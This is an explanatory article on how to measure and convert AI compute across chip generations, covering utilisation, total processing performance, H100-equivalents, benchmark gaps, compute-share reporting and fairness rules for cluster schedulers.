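# Measuring compute quotas and reporting thresholds when accelerator generations differ in throughput

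## Chips, speed and operations

Equal numbers of artificial intelligence chips can provide different amounts of computing power, which makes the chip an unreliable unit for quotas, limits and reports, even though it is the obvious one. Suppose two research groups on the same cluster each have a quota of 1,000 chips, but one group's chips are a newer generation that runs 2.5 times as fast. In any month, that group can do up to 2.5 times as much computing as the other, or finish the same job in two fifths of the time.

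Accelerators are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models, lists more than 180 accelerators in its *Machine learning hardware* database. A generation is a family of accelerators that a maker releases together, such as Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 of 2022, or the Blackwell chips that followed them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that raw performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, so a gap of 2.5 times represents roughly two years of progress.

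The problem recurs because old chips stay in service beside new ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. As a result, chip counts and computing power diverge. By late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips but accounted for over 66% of the computing capacity in use, or about twice as much per chip as its competitors. Counts and computing power can also diverge within one product line. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in units in the third quarter of 2026, while the computing power shipped doubled because the mix had shifted to more powerful chips.

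### What a chip's speed means

An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Speed is operations per second, written FLOP/s. Accelerators do much of their arithmetic with a single instruction that multiplies and then adds. Some software tools count that instruction as one operation, while chip makers usually count it as two. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses two, to match the makers' figures. Confusing the two conventions causes an error of a factor of two, which is nearly as large as the gap between the generations in the example.

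A chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits reduces precision but speeds up arithmetic. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the throughput, and the common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The H100 follows this rule between 16 and 8 bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives its peaks as about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. The rule does not hold between 32 and 16 bits, where the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed is 67 trillion, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, mostly because the 16-bit figure comes from dedicated matrix circuits.

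Manufacturers' datasheets also need careful reading. NVIDIA lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, marked with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity, meaning that many of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Without sparsity, the speed is half that. The H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity is also 1,979 trillion, so a cluster manager who copies the number without its conditions can easily be wrong by a factor of two. For the same reason, a claim that a chip is "2.5 times as fast" is incomplete unless it specifies the number format.

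These figures are all for peak throughput, the highest speed a chip can reach in theory at a stated number format. Delivered throughput is the speed a particular workload reaches in practice. Utilisation is delivered throughput divided by peak throughput, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs that span many chips.

The shortfall has ordinary causes. A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have arrived from its memory, and for data-heavy jobs the memory is slower than the arithmetic. When a job runs on many chips, they also wait for each other's results to cross the network. Some jobs don't divide neatly over a chip's many cores. The published figures, most of them from the early 2020s, vary a lot:

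- Epoch AI's own tests of image-processing networks on single GPUs reached between 30% and 75%.
- A team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was actively trying to raise utilisation got 43% to 52% when training large language models across many machines.
- One published estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was 25%.

Utilisation can differ between generations, which affects how they compare. Epoch AI found that the peak speed of accelerators had doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory supplies data, had doubled only about every four years. A program that kept an old chip fairly busy may therefore leave a newer one waiting for data. If the old chips in the example run at 50% utilisation and the new ones at 30%, the group with new chips is ahead by a factor of 1.5 rather than the 2.5 on the datasheet.

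Engineers can also raise utilisation. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, reported in September 2025, which assigns the memory-heavy phase of running a model to one set of chips and the arithmetic-heavy phase to another. This raises utilisation significantly without changing peak FLOP/s. Something similar seems to be happening across the whole stock of chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity at peak 8-bit speed had grown 2.6 times.

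### From chips to operations

Chips, FLOP/s and FLOP measure different kinds of thing. The chips someone holds are a stock. FLOP/s is a rate, and it says how fast that stock could compute, or does compute, at a given moment. Operations done are work, and work accumulates for as long as the chips run. One equation links them:

**chips × time × speed × utilisation = operations**

Time is in seconds and speed is the peak FLOP/s of one chip. The European Commission (2025) gives the same equation, C = N × L × H × U, in its guidelines for companies that must estimate how much computing went into a model. The table applies it to the two groups for a 30-day month. It assumes peaks of 400 trillion and 1,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip in the same number format, and 40% utilisation for both.

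| | Group with old chips | Group with new chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips held (stock) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Peak speed of all chips (rate) | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Delivered speed at 40% (rate) | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Operations in 30 days (work) | 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 10.4 × 10²³ FLOP |

Chips and time enter the equation only as a product, so people often report that product, in chip-hours or chip-days. The developers of iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, reported that training took roughly 2,500 days on V100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2017. Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds, the V100's 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, which gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The same number of chip-days on H100s, at the same utilisation, would give nearly eight times as many operations. Because chip-days leave out chip speed, a cluster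 that allocates them treats the two groups in the example exactly as unequally as one that allocates chips.

Many real fleets mix generations, so the speed term needs an average. The Commission's rule is to weight each type's peak speed by the number of chips of that type. If one training run used all 2,000 chips in the example, the average peak would be 700 trillion FLOP/s. The rule works well when every type has the same utilisation. If the old chips run at 50% and the new ones at 30%, calculating each generation separately and adding the results gives 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s of delivered speed. Using the average peak and a plain average utilisation of 40% gives 5.6 × 10¹⁷, which is 12% too high. The Commission accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%, so this error would be allowed, but the separate calculation avoids it.

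The equation can also be used to break down past growth in training compute (the operations that go into training a model). *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributed about 40% of this growth to larger numbers of chips, about 27% to faster chips and about 33% to longer runs. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the analysis, partly because it had too few data points. If these shares are right, someone tracking only the number of chips per training run would have missed more than half of the growth.

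Rates and totals are easy to confuse, partly because people write "FLOPs" both for operations and for operations per second. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a legal summary, describes training compute as the "cumulative number of floating point operations per second" used to train a model. The "per second" is a mistake, because the Commission's quantity is a total number of operations. The petaFLOP-day looks like a rate but is also a total, equal to the roughly 10²⁰ operations that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in a day.

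Unlike chips and speed, work can be counted without knowing anything about the hardware. For large language models of the usual kind, the Commission offers a second method, which calculates operations as approximately 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of tokens (the word fragments the model trains on). The formula has no term for chips, so a training run has the same total on slow old chips as on fast new ones, as long as every operation counts the same. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format.

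### Quotas, caps and reporting thresholds

Three kinds of rule use these units. The first is a quota, the amount of computing power that a user, company or country has a right to. Quotas usually apply to shared clusters, where a university department or a company's research teams draw on one pool of machines and a scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) keeps each of them to its share. Users compare their shares, so their complaints are likely to be about fairness. Applying the standard fairness criteria, such as making the worst-off user's share as large as possible, requires a unit for measuring shares.

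A cap limits what a company or country may hold without permission, whether one government imposes it or several agree on it. Evasion is a bigger worry here than fairness. Under a cap of 1,000 chips, a holder of old chips could replace them all with new ones, have 2.5 times the computing power and still comply. A cap also has to define "hold", because AI developers run much of their work on machines that belong to someone else. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* treats the computing power a developer uses as a separate quantity from what it owns.

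A reporting threshold allows training runs of any size but requires developers to tell a regulator about those above a certain size. Under the EU's AI Act the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and developers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets it or they expect it to, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts operations as a useful proxy for a model's capabilities until better measures mature, and argues that thresholds need clear standards for how developers measure and report them. At the delivered speeds in the table, the group with new chips would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 290 days and the group with old chips after about 720, and both would have to file the same report.

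Governments and researchers have devised units meant to put different chips on one scale. US export controls use total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed times the bit length of its operations. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak 8-bit speed, but warns that the conversion is approximate and depends on the use. Choosing among these units requires deciding in what respect holders of different chip generations should be treated alike, and which unit does that.

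The two groups already hold equal numbers of chips. The group with old chips would need 2,500 of them to match the new chips' peak speed, or 1,500 to match their delivered speed if utilisation is 50% on the old chips and 30% on the new. Both figures assume a job can spread over the extra machines without losing speed. If a job has to run as one tightly connected whole, the extra old chips may help much less, and possibly no number of them would be enough.

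## Converting chips of different generations into one unit

Anyone who adds up a mixed stock of chips has to decide how many old chips one new chip is worth. The United States needed such a weight for its export controls, which cover chips above a certain performance, and it settled on total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that writes the controls, defines it as follows:

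**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, at which a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count that step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed a datasheet already lists. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so multiplying a 16-bit number by an 8-bit one counts as a 16-bit operation. If a chip contains several processing units, the agency adds up their scores.

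Most chips work in several number formats, and each format gives a candidate score. The agency takes the highest. It uses the theoretical maximum speed, which it assumes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. It also uses the dense speed, meaning the speed without sparsity. The H100 works out like this:

- at 32 bits, 67 × 32 = 2,144
- at 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
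- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

So the H100's TPP is about 15,800. With sparsity, the 16-bit speed would give 31,664.

The table gives the dense peak speed of six chips in trillions of operations per second and their memory bandwidth in terabytes per second. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The GB200 and GB300 entries are for a single Blackwell chip in Nvidia's rack-sized systems. Amazon makes Trainium2, and Huawei makes the Ascend 910C.

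| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 990 | 1,979 | none | 3.35 | 15,800 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 4.0 | 2,400 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8.0 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8.0 | 60,000 |
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | none | 2.9 | 10,700 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 1,600 | none | 3.2 | 12,800 |

The 8-bit speeds of the GB200 and Trainium2 come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The H100 and Blackwell bandwidths come from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specification pages by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The other figures are published specifications, except the Ascend's 8-bit speed, which assumes the usual doubling from 16 bits. Huawei's figures are round numbers, and outside estimates are slightly lower. Nvidia also sells Blackwell as the B200, which is slightly slower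 than the GB200. It performs 9,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, for a TPP of 36,000. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits for its next platform, Vera Rubin. If all of that is dense arithmetic, the TPP would be 200,000, or nearly 13 H100s.

### Why the formula includes bit length

Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its maker adds circuits that split each 16-bit unit into two 8-bit units, and later into four 4-bit units. The chip now does 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 4,000 trillion at 4 bits. On a plain count of operations, its score has quadrupled, although it handles no more bits per second. Multiplying trillions of operations per second by bit length gives 16,000 in all three formats. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion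 at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

This works as long as halving the bits doubles the speed, but the GB300's 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, so its TPP is 60,000. The GB200, which matches it at 8 and 16 bits, has a TPP of 40,000. A job that uses 8-bit numbers gets no extra arithmetic speed from the additional 20,000. A multiplier circuit shrinks faster than its inputs do, so a designer who devotes enough of the chip to very short formats can more than double the speed at each halving. TPP therefore removes most, but not all, of the advantage of low precision.

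### H100-equivalents

TPP is hard to picture, so analysts often quote H100-equivalents instead. The usual conversion divides a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, but the same division works for any format, for TPP, or for memory bandwidth. The next table gives all of these ratios. The 4-bit column is based on the assumption that a chip without 4-bit circuits handles 4-bit numbers at its 8-bit speed.

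| Chip | By 16-bit speed | By 8-bit speed | By 4-bit speed | By TPP | By memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Trainium2 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

For chips with no 4-bit circuits, the choice between 16 bits, 8 bits and TPP hardly matters, but a company with 1,000 GB300s could defensibly count them as 2,500, 3,800 or 7,600 H100-equivalents. There was little reason to use the 4-bit figure while most AI work ran at 8 or 16 bits. As more work moves to 4 bits, an H100 counts for less relative to a GB300, even though neither chip has changed.

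The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In an analysis of 24 chips, Epoch AI measures performance per dollar in TPP rather than 8-bit speed. At late-2025 prices, it finds that a GB300 gives 2.33 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100, and a GB200 gives 1.76 times as much. Converted to 8-bit speed, the GB300's figure falls to about 1.55 while the GB200's stays at 1.76, so the GB200 becomes the better buy.

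### How supercomputer controls handled the same problem

In the 1990s, long before AI chips existed, the United States and its allies compared unlike computers for export control by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, this measure adjusted for bit length, but more weakly. It multiplied a processor's speed by 1/3 plus the bit length divided by 96, which comes to 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits and 1/2 at 16 bits. A processor that ran twice as fast at 32 bits as at 64 bits therefore scored a third higher on its 32-bit speed. TPP's full weighting largely removes this advantage for shorter numbers. The MTOPS formula also gave credit for integer arithmetic, and it added extra processors at a discount that depended on how they were connected, so calculating a score for a large machine took considerable effort.

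In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, following an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls. By then, ordinary commercial processors and clusters built from them had MTOPS scores once reached only by supercomputers. Officials wanted a simpler measure that better reflected the scientific simulations they worried about, which mostly need 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. So adjusted peak performance counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second).

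Those two factors are a crude allowance for utilisation. Vector machines tended to reach a larger share of their peak speed on simulations, so a teraflop of vector hardware counted for three times as much as a teraflop of non-vector hardware. TPP has no such allowance and counts performance as if every chip could reach the same share of its peak.

The 2023 rule still uses the older unit, adjusted peak performance, to control computers above 70 weighted teraflops, alongside the controls on chips by TPP. But this unit is useless for comparing AI accelerators, because a chip with no 64-bit circuits scores zero however fast it runs at 8 bits.

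### What chips deliver when people measure them

The obvious way to test a weight is to run the same job on both generations and time it. For training, the standard source is MLPerf Training, a set of timed jobs that chip makers and cloud companies run under common rules from the industry consortium MLCommons. The table compares Nvidia's reported results from the June and November 2025 rounds with the weights from the specifications. Each row compares equal numbers of chips, with the H100 generation as the baseline.

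| New chip | Training job | Measured speed-up | Ratio by 8-bit speed | Ratio by TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 | Training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B200 | Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, a smaller one | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GB300 | Training Llama 3.1 405B | over 4 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| GB300 | Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | nearly 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

TPP works reasonably well as a unit for training. The GB200 ran the largest job 2.2 times as fast as the older chips, with a peak 2.5 times as high, so it reached about 87% of their utilisation. If the older chips ran at 40%, the GB200 ran at about 35%. TPP fits the GB300 results better than 8-bit speed does because Nvidia used 4-bit arithmetic in those runs. Some of the gain also came from better software, since the rounds took place at different times. These are Nvidia's own results on jobs its engineers had tuned,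 so an ordinary team's speed-up could be quite different.

For inference, which means running a trained model, SemiAnalysis measured gains of up to 55 times for the GB200 system over the H100, even though the TPP ratio is only 2.5. For the GB300 system, it reports gains of up to 65 times when both chips use 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 8-bit ones. The H100 baseline already included the main software optimisations.

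Each of those "up to" figures is the largest gap across many ways of running the system. The gap also depends heavily on the model. In a benchmark that replays sessions of AI coding agents, NVIDIA reports that the GB300 system delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 system on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. By comparison, the GB300 has only about 2.5 times as much TPP per megawatt, based on Epoch AI's server power figures of 1,275 watts per H200 and 1,944 per GB300. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100.

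#### Where the gaps come from

TPP can misjudge a chip's inference performance partly because it leaves out memory bandwidth. To produce each new word, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, but it does fairly little arithmetic on what it reads. According to Epoch AI, memory bandwidth rather than computing speed often limits inference. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but 119% of its bandwidth, so it is far better for some inference work than its TPP suggests.

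Memory bandwidth can't explain a 55-fold gap, because a Blackwell chip has only about 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100, almost the same as the ratio of their TPPs. The connections between chips have a larger effect. Many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each word. A big model's experts are spread across many chips, which sit idle waiting for each other if the links between them are slow. *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, by the analyst firm Signal65, found that eight-chip systems from both Nvidia and AMD hit a performance ceiling for this reason when they ran DeepSeek-R1 on more than one machine. The GB200 system joins 72 chips in one fast network. Much of the gap therefore comes from the network rather than the chip, and a Blackwell chip in an eight-chip box has nearly the same TPP as one in a GB200 system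 but lacks most of that advantage.

Latency, the delay before a piece of data arrives, also matters. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that the B200's memory bandwidth should allow up to 3,047 tokens per second for a single user on the model it examined. It finds that GPUs fall far short of this because the software has to start and synchronise many small tasks, and those delays add up. Memory bandwidth has risen two to three times with each generation, but memory latency hasn't improved.

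Conversion weights also depend on software. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), which launched SemiAnalysis's benchmark, points out that new hardware arrives about once a year while the software that runs models on it changes every day. A weight measured in March may therefore be wrong by June for the same two chips. SemiAnalysis also found AMD's chips competitive with Nvidia's when it switched on some of the main inference optimisations, but uncompetitive when it combined all three that the leading labs use. Specification sheets would not show this difference because it came from the software. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from a venture capital firm, estimates that software can make performance differ by up to 19 times between chips with the same peak speed. An investor's figure deserves some caution, but it is in the same range as the other measurements.

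TPP might be far off for a single pair of chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has more than five times the TPP of Nvidia's H20, but ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, judges the 910C slightly worse for training. The article gives no measurement to support this, so it is weak evidence for any exact ratio. It still prefers FLOP/s to chip counts, because a chip count treats the processor in a washing machine as equal to a Blackwell.

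### Why no single weight fits every workload

Suppose a new chip runs workload A 1.5 times as fast as an old chip and workload B 3 times as fast. A cluster manager or regulator wants a single weight for converting each new chip into a fixed number of old ones. The table shows the result of trading 100 old chips for the number of new chips that is equivalent under each weight. The last two columns give the speed on each workload after the trade, where the speed before the trade is 100.

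| Weight | New chips received | Speed on A | Speed on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 67 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| 2.12 | 47 | 71 | 141 |
| 3 | 33 | 50 | 100 |

No row has 100 in both columns, and no other weight would produce one. A weight of w overstates the new chip by a factor of w/1.5 for workload A and understates it by a factor of 3/w for workload B. The product of these two factors is always 2, so they can't both be 1, and the larger is at least √2, or about 1.41. The weight that minimizes the worse error is √(1.5 × 3), about 2.12, which is off by that factor for both workloads.

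The same argument applies to any range of speed-ups. If the smallest is s and the largest is S, the best weight is √(s × S), which is still wrong by a factor of √(S/s) at each end. For the GB300 in the two training jobs, with speed-ups of roughly 4 and 5, the error is about 12%, which most people could accept. For the GB200, with a speed-up of 2.2 in training and 55 in inference, the best weight is 11, which is five times too high for training and five times too low for inference.

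A weight can be exactly right for a particular mixture of work. Suppose new chips run A 1.5 times as fast as old chips and B 3 times as fast. If a holder's old chips split their time evenly between A and B, new chips would finish the same work in half the time (0.5/1.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.5), so the right weight is 2. If the old chips spend 80% of their time on B, the right weight is 2.5. Because holders have different mixtures, each can still gain when the weight is right only on average. At a weight of 2, people with B-type work will ask for new chips and people with A-type work will keep their old ones. A cluster scheduler can avoid this by recording each job's speed on each type of chip, but a regulator who counts a company's whole stock usually has no such records.

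### The case for a rough public weight

A rough conversion weight may still be the best available. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts China's chips in H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. It acknowledges that this measure leaves out memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software, but uses it "until we have something better."

Much of TPP's appeal is that outsiders can check it. The Bureau of Industry and Security relies on the speeds that manufacturers claim, so an exporter, a customs officer or a rival can work out a chip's TPP from a brochure in a minute. The agency had some reason to value this, since a commenter on its 2022 rule had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. The agency disagreed, but it rewrote the definition of controlled chips in 2023 partly to simplify the calculations.

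A benchmark would be more accurate for the workload it measures, but someone has to choose the workload. Results for the GB200 range from 2.2 to 55, so a company that wanted its new chips to count for little would argue for a training benchmark, and its competitors would argue for inference. Benchmark results also change with software, while a chip's peak speed stays fixed. A company could exceed a cap based on measured throughput without buying any chips if its engineers found a faster way to run a model.

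The error from a rough weight can also be small compared with other errors in the total. ChinaTalk's count of chips came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and its companion estimate, based on the workloads China has to run, came to nearly the same total. ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring in or how much computing China rents abroad. The companion estimate also depends on the share of China's chips working at a given time, estimated at 10% to 30%. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 7%. A 12% error in one generation's weight would not change the conclusions that such an uncertain total can support.

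This defence is weaker when the errors are all in the same direction, because they then don't cancel in a large total. This happens with inference, where newer systems deliver more than their peak speed suggests, so a count of H100-equivalents misses much of the recent growth in capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

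Using two public weights, one for training and one for inference, would remove most of the error in the GB200 example. But a chip that trains a model this month can serve customers the next, so an inspector would have to know what the chips are doing as well as which chips they are. For a rule about the stock of chips a company or country holds, a single peak-based weight seems better, provided nobody reads it as a measure of how many customers the chips can serve. For comparing inference capacity, an index like Li's is better.

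### Percentages also need a conversion

A percentage avoids converting between chip generations only if its numerator and denominator contain the same mix of chips, because otherwise the units don't cancel.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a percentage in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report, among other things, how they divide their computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Of the research computing that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety projects. Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less computing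 power than training the largest models. It also argues that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

Infobae gives the 6% without a unit, so it could be a share of chip-hours, H100-equivalent hours, electricity or money. For Anthropic these shares would differ, because the company uses several kinds of chip. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing describes using Amazon Trainium chips, Google TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, without giving the quantity of each. The filing reports computing costs in dollars.

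The choice of unit could change a workload's share of a company's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about half of Anthropic's electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and that a megawatt of Trainium2 provides 754 H100-equivalents, compared with 977 for a megawatt of the company's other chips. On these estimates, a workload that used all the Trainium2 chips and no others would be about 50% of the total by electricity and about 44% by 8-bit speed.

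An uneven division of the chips can produce a much larger difference. Take an imaginary company that does research on 50,000 H100s and 50,000 GB300s, all running for a full week. The safety researchers have 10,000 of the H100s and none of the GB300s. Their share is:

- 10% of chip-hours
- 5.7% by peak 8-bit speed, where a GB300 counts as 2.53 H100s
- 4.2% by TPP, where it counts as 3.79
- 2.3% by peak 4-bit speed, where it counts as 7.58

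If the safety researchers had 10,000 GB300s and no H100s instead, their share would still be 10% of chip-hours, but 14% by 8-bit speed and 16% by TPP. In either case, the company could accurately report the share in whichever unit made its safety work look largest.

Whatever weights a company uses, the overall share is a weighted average of the shares within each chip family, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. In the first case, safety work has 20% of the H100s and none of the GB300s, so no choice of weights could give more than 20%. If safety work had 6% of every chip family, its share would be 6% in any unit that gives each family a fixed weight. Anthropic's 6% is therefore sensitive to the unit only if its safety teams use a different mixture of chips from everyone else.

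To make such figures checkable, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log the chip type and hours for every workload, convert the hours into one unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios together with the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The ratios would let readers see what the company had assumed. If companies also published the hours for each chip family, readers could apply their own weights and see whether the answer changed.

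## Max-min and dominant-resource fairness when chips differ

Even with a unit for computing power, a cluster's managers need a rule for dividing it. Many schedulers use max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off user's share as large as possible, then the next worst-off user's, and so on. The rule is simple when everyone shares one kind of chip. It is harder to apply when jobs also need memory, and harder still when the cluster mixes chip generations, because users with equal shares may care a great deal about which chips they get.

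### One kind of chip

The usual way to calculate a max-min division is progressive filling, which starts every user at zero and raises all the shares at the same rate. When a user has as much as they want, their share stays fixed while the others keep rising until the resource runs out.

Suppose four research groups share 1,000 identical chips and want 100, 250, 500 and 600 of them. All four shares rise together to 100, which satisfies the first group and leaves 600 chips. The other three rise to 250, which satisfies the second group and leaves 150. The last two split those and end with 325 each. Neither can get more unless a group with no more than 325 chips gives some up. If some groups are entitled to more than others, the scheduler raises their shares faster, so a group with weight 2 ends up with twice as much as one with weight 1.

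Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, list two advantages of max-min fairness in their slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*. Each of n users can always get at least 1/n of the resource, and users gain nothing by exaggerating their demand. Users who already have all the chips they want would only receive extra chips they can't use, and users who are still short get the same share however much they ask for.

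Users try to cheat when a rule allows it. In one case from the slides, a cloud provider set separate quotas for the map and reduce phases of a data-processing job. Some users found the map quota too low and ran their map work under the reduce quota. In another, a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time, so users ran pointless loops to raise their utilization.

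### Several resources

Jobs need both processors and memory, and some need far more of one than the other. Giving every user the same number of tasks doesn't work, because users decide how big a task is. If one user's tasks are twice as large as another's, equal numbers of tasks give the first user two thirds of the cluster, and the second can even out the shares by relabelling every two tasks as one.

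*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi et al., 2011) proposed dominant-resource fairness (DRF). A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and that fraction is their dominant share. DRF applies max-min fairness to the dominant shares.

"Dominant Resource Fairness: Fair Allocation of Multiple Resource Types" gives the example of a cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPU. The scheduler repeatedly launches a task for the user who holds the smaller share of their dominant resource. Both shares start at zero, so it can begin with either user.

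| Task launched | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs in use | Memory in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's first | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| B's first | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 GB |
| A's second | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 GB |
| B's second | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 GB |
| A's third | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 GB |

The CPUs have now run out, with A running three tasks and B two. A holds two thirds of the memory and B two thirds of the CPUs. Four gigabytes of memory sit idle because neither user can run another task without a CPU. If each user had taken half the cluster, A could have run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5.

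Well-known cluster managers such as YARN and Mesos use DRF, so how it treats mixed chips is a practical matter.

### Four properties of a good rule

Researchers usually judge sharing rules by four properties:

- Sharing incentive: every user does at least as well as they would with a private cluster containing 1/n of every resource.
- Envy-freeness: no user would do better with another user's allocation.
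- Strategy-proofness: no user can do better by misreporting what their jobs need.
- Pareto efficiency: nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse.

DRF has all four properties. The reasons are easiest to see if every user needs some of every resource, has plenty of work and can run fractions of a task. Then all users end with the same dominant share, s, and no user holds more than a share s of any resource.

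Pareto efficiency holds because filling stops only when some resource runs out. Every user needs that resource for every task, so nobody can run more unless someone else gives some up. The sharing incentive holds because the n users together hold all of that resource and each holds at most s of it, where s is their common dominant share. So s is at least 1/n, the dominant share each user would get from a private cluster.

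A would do better with B's allocation only if it contained more than s of A's dominant resource. B holds at most s of any resource, so there is no envy.

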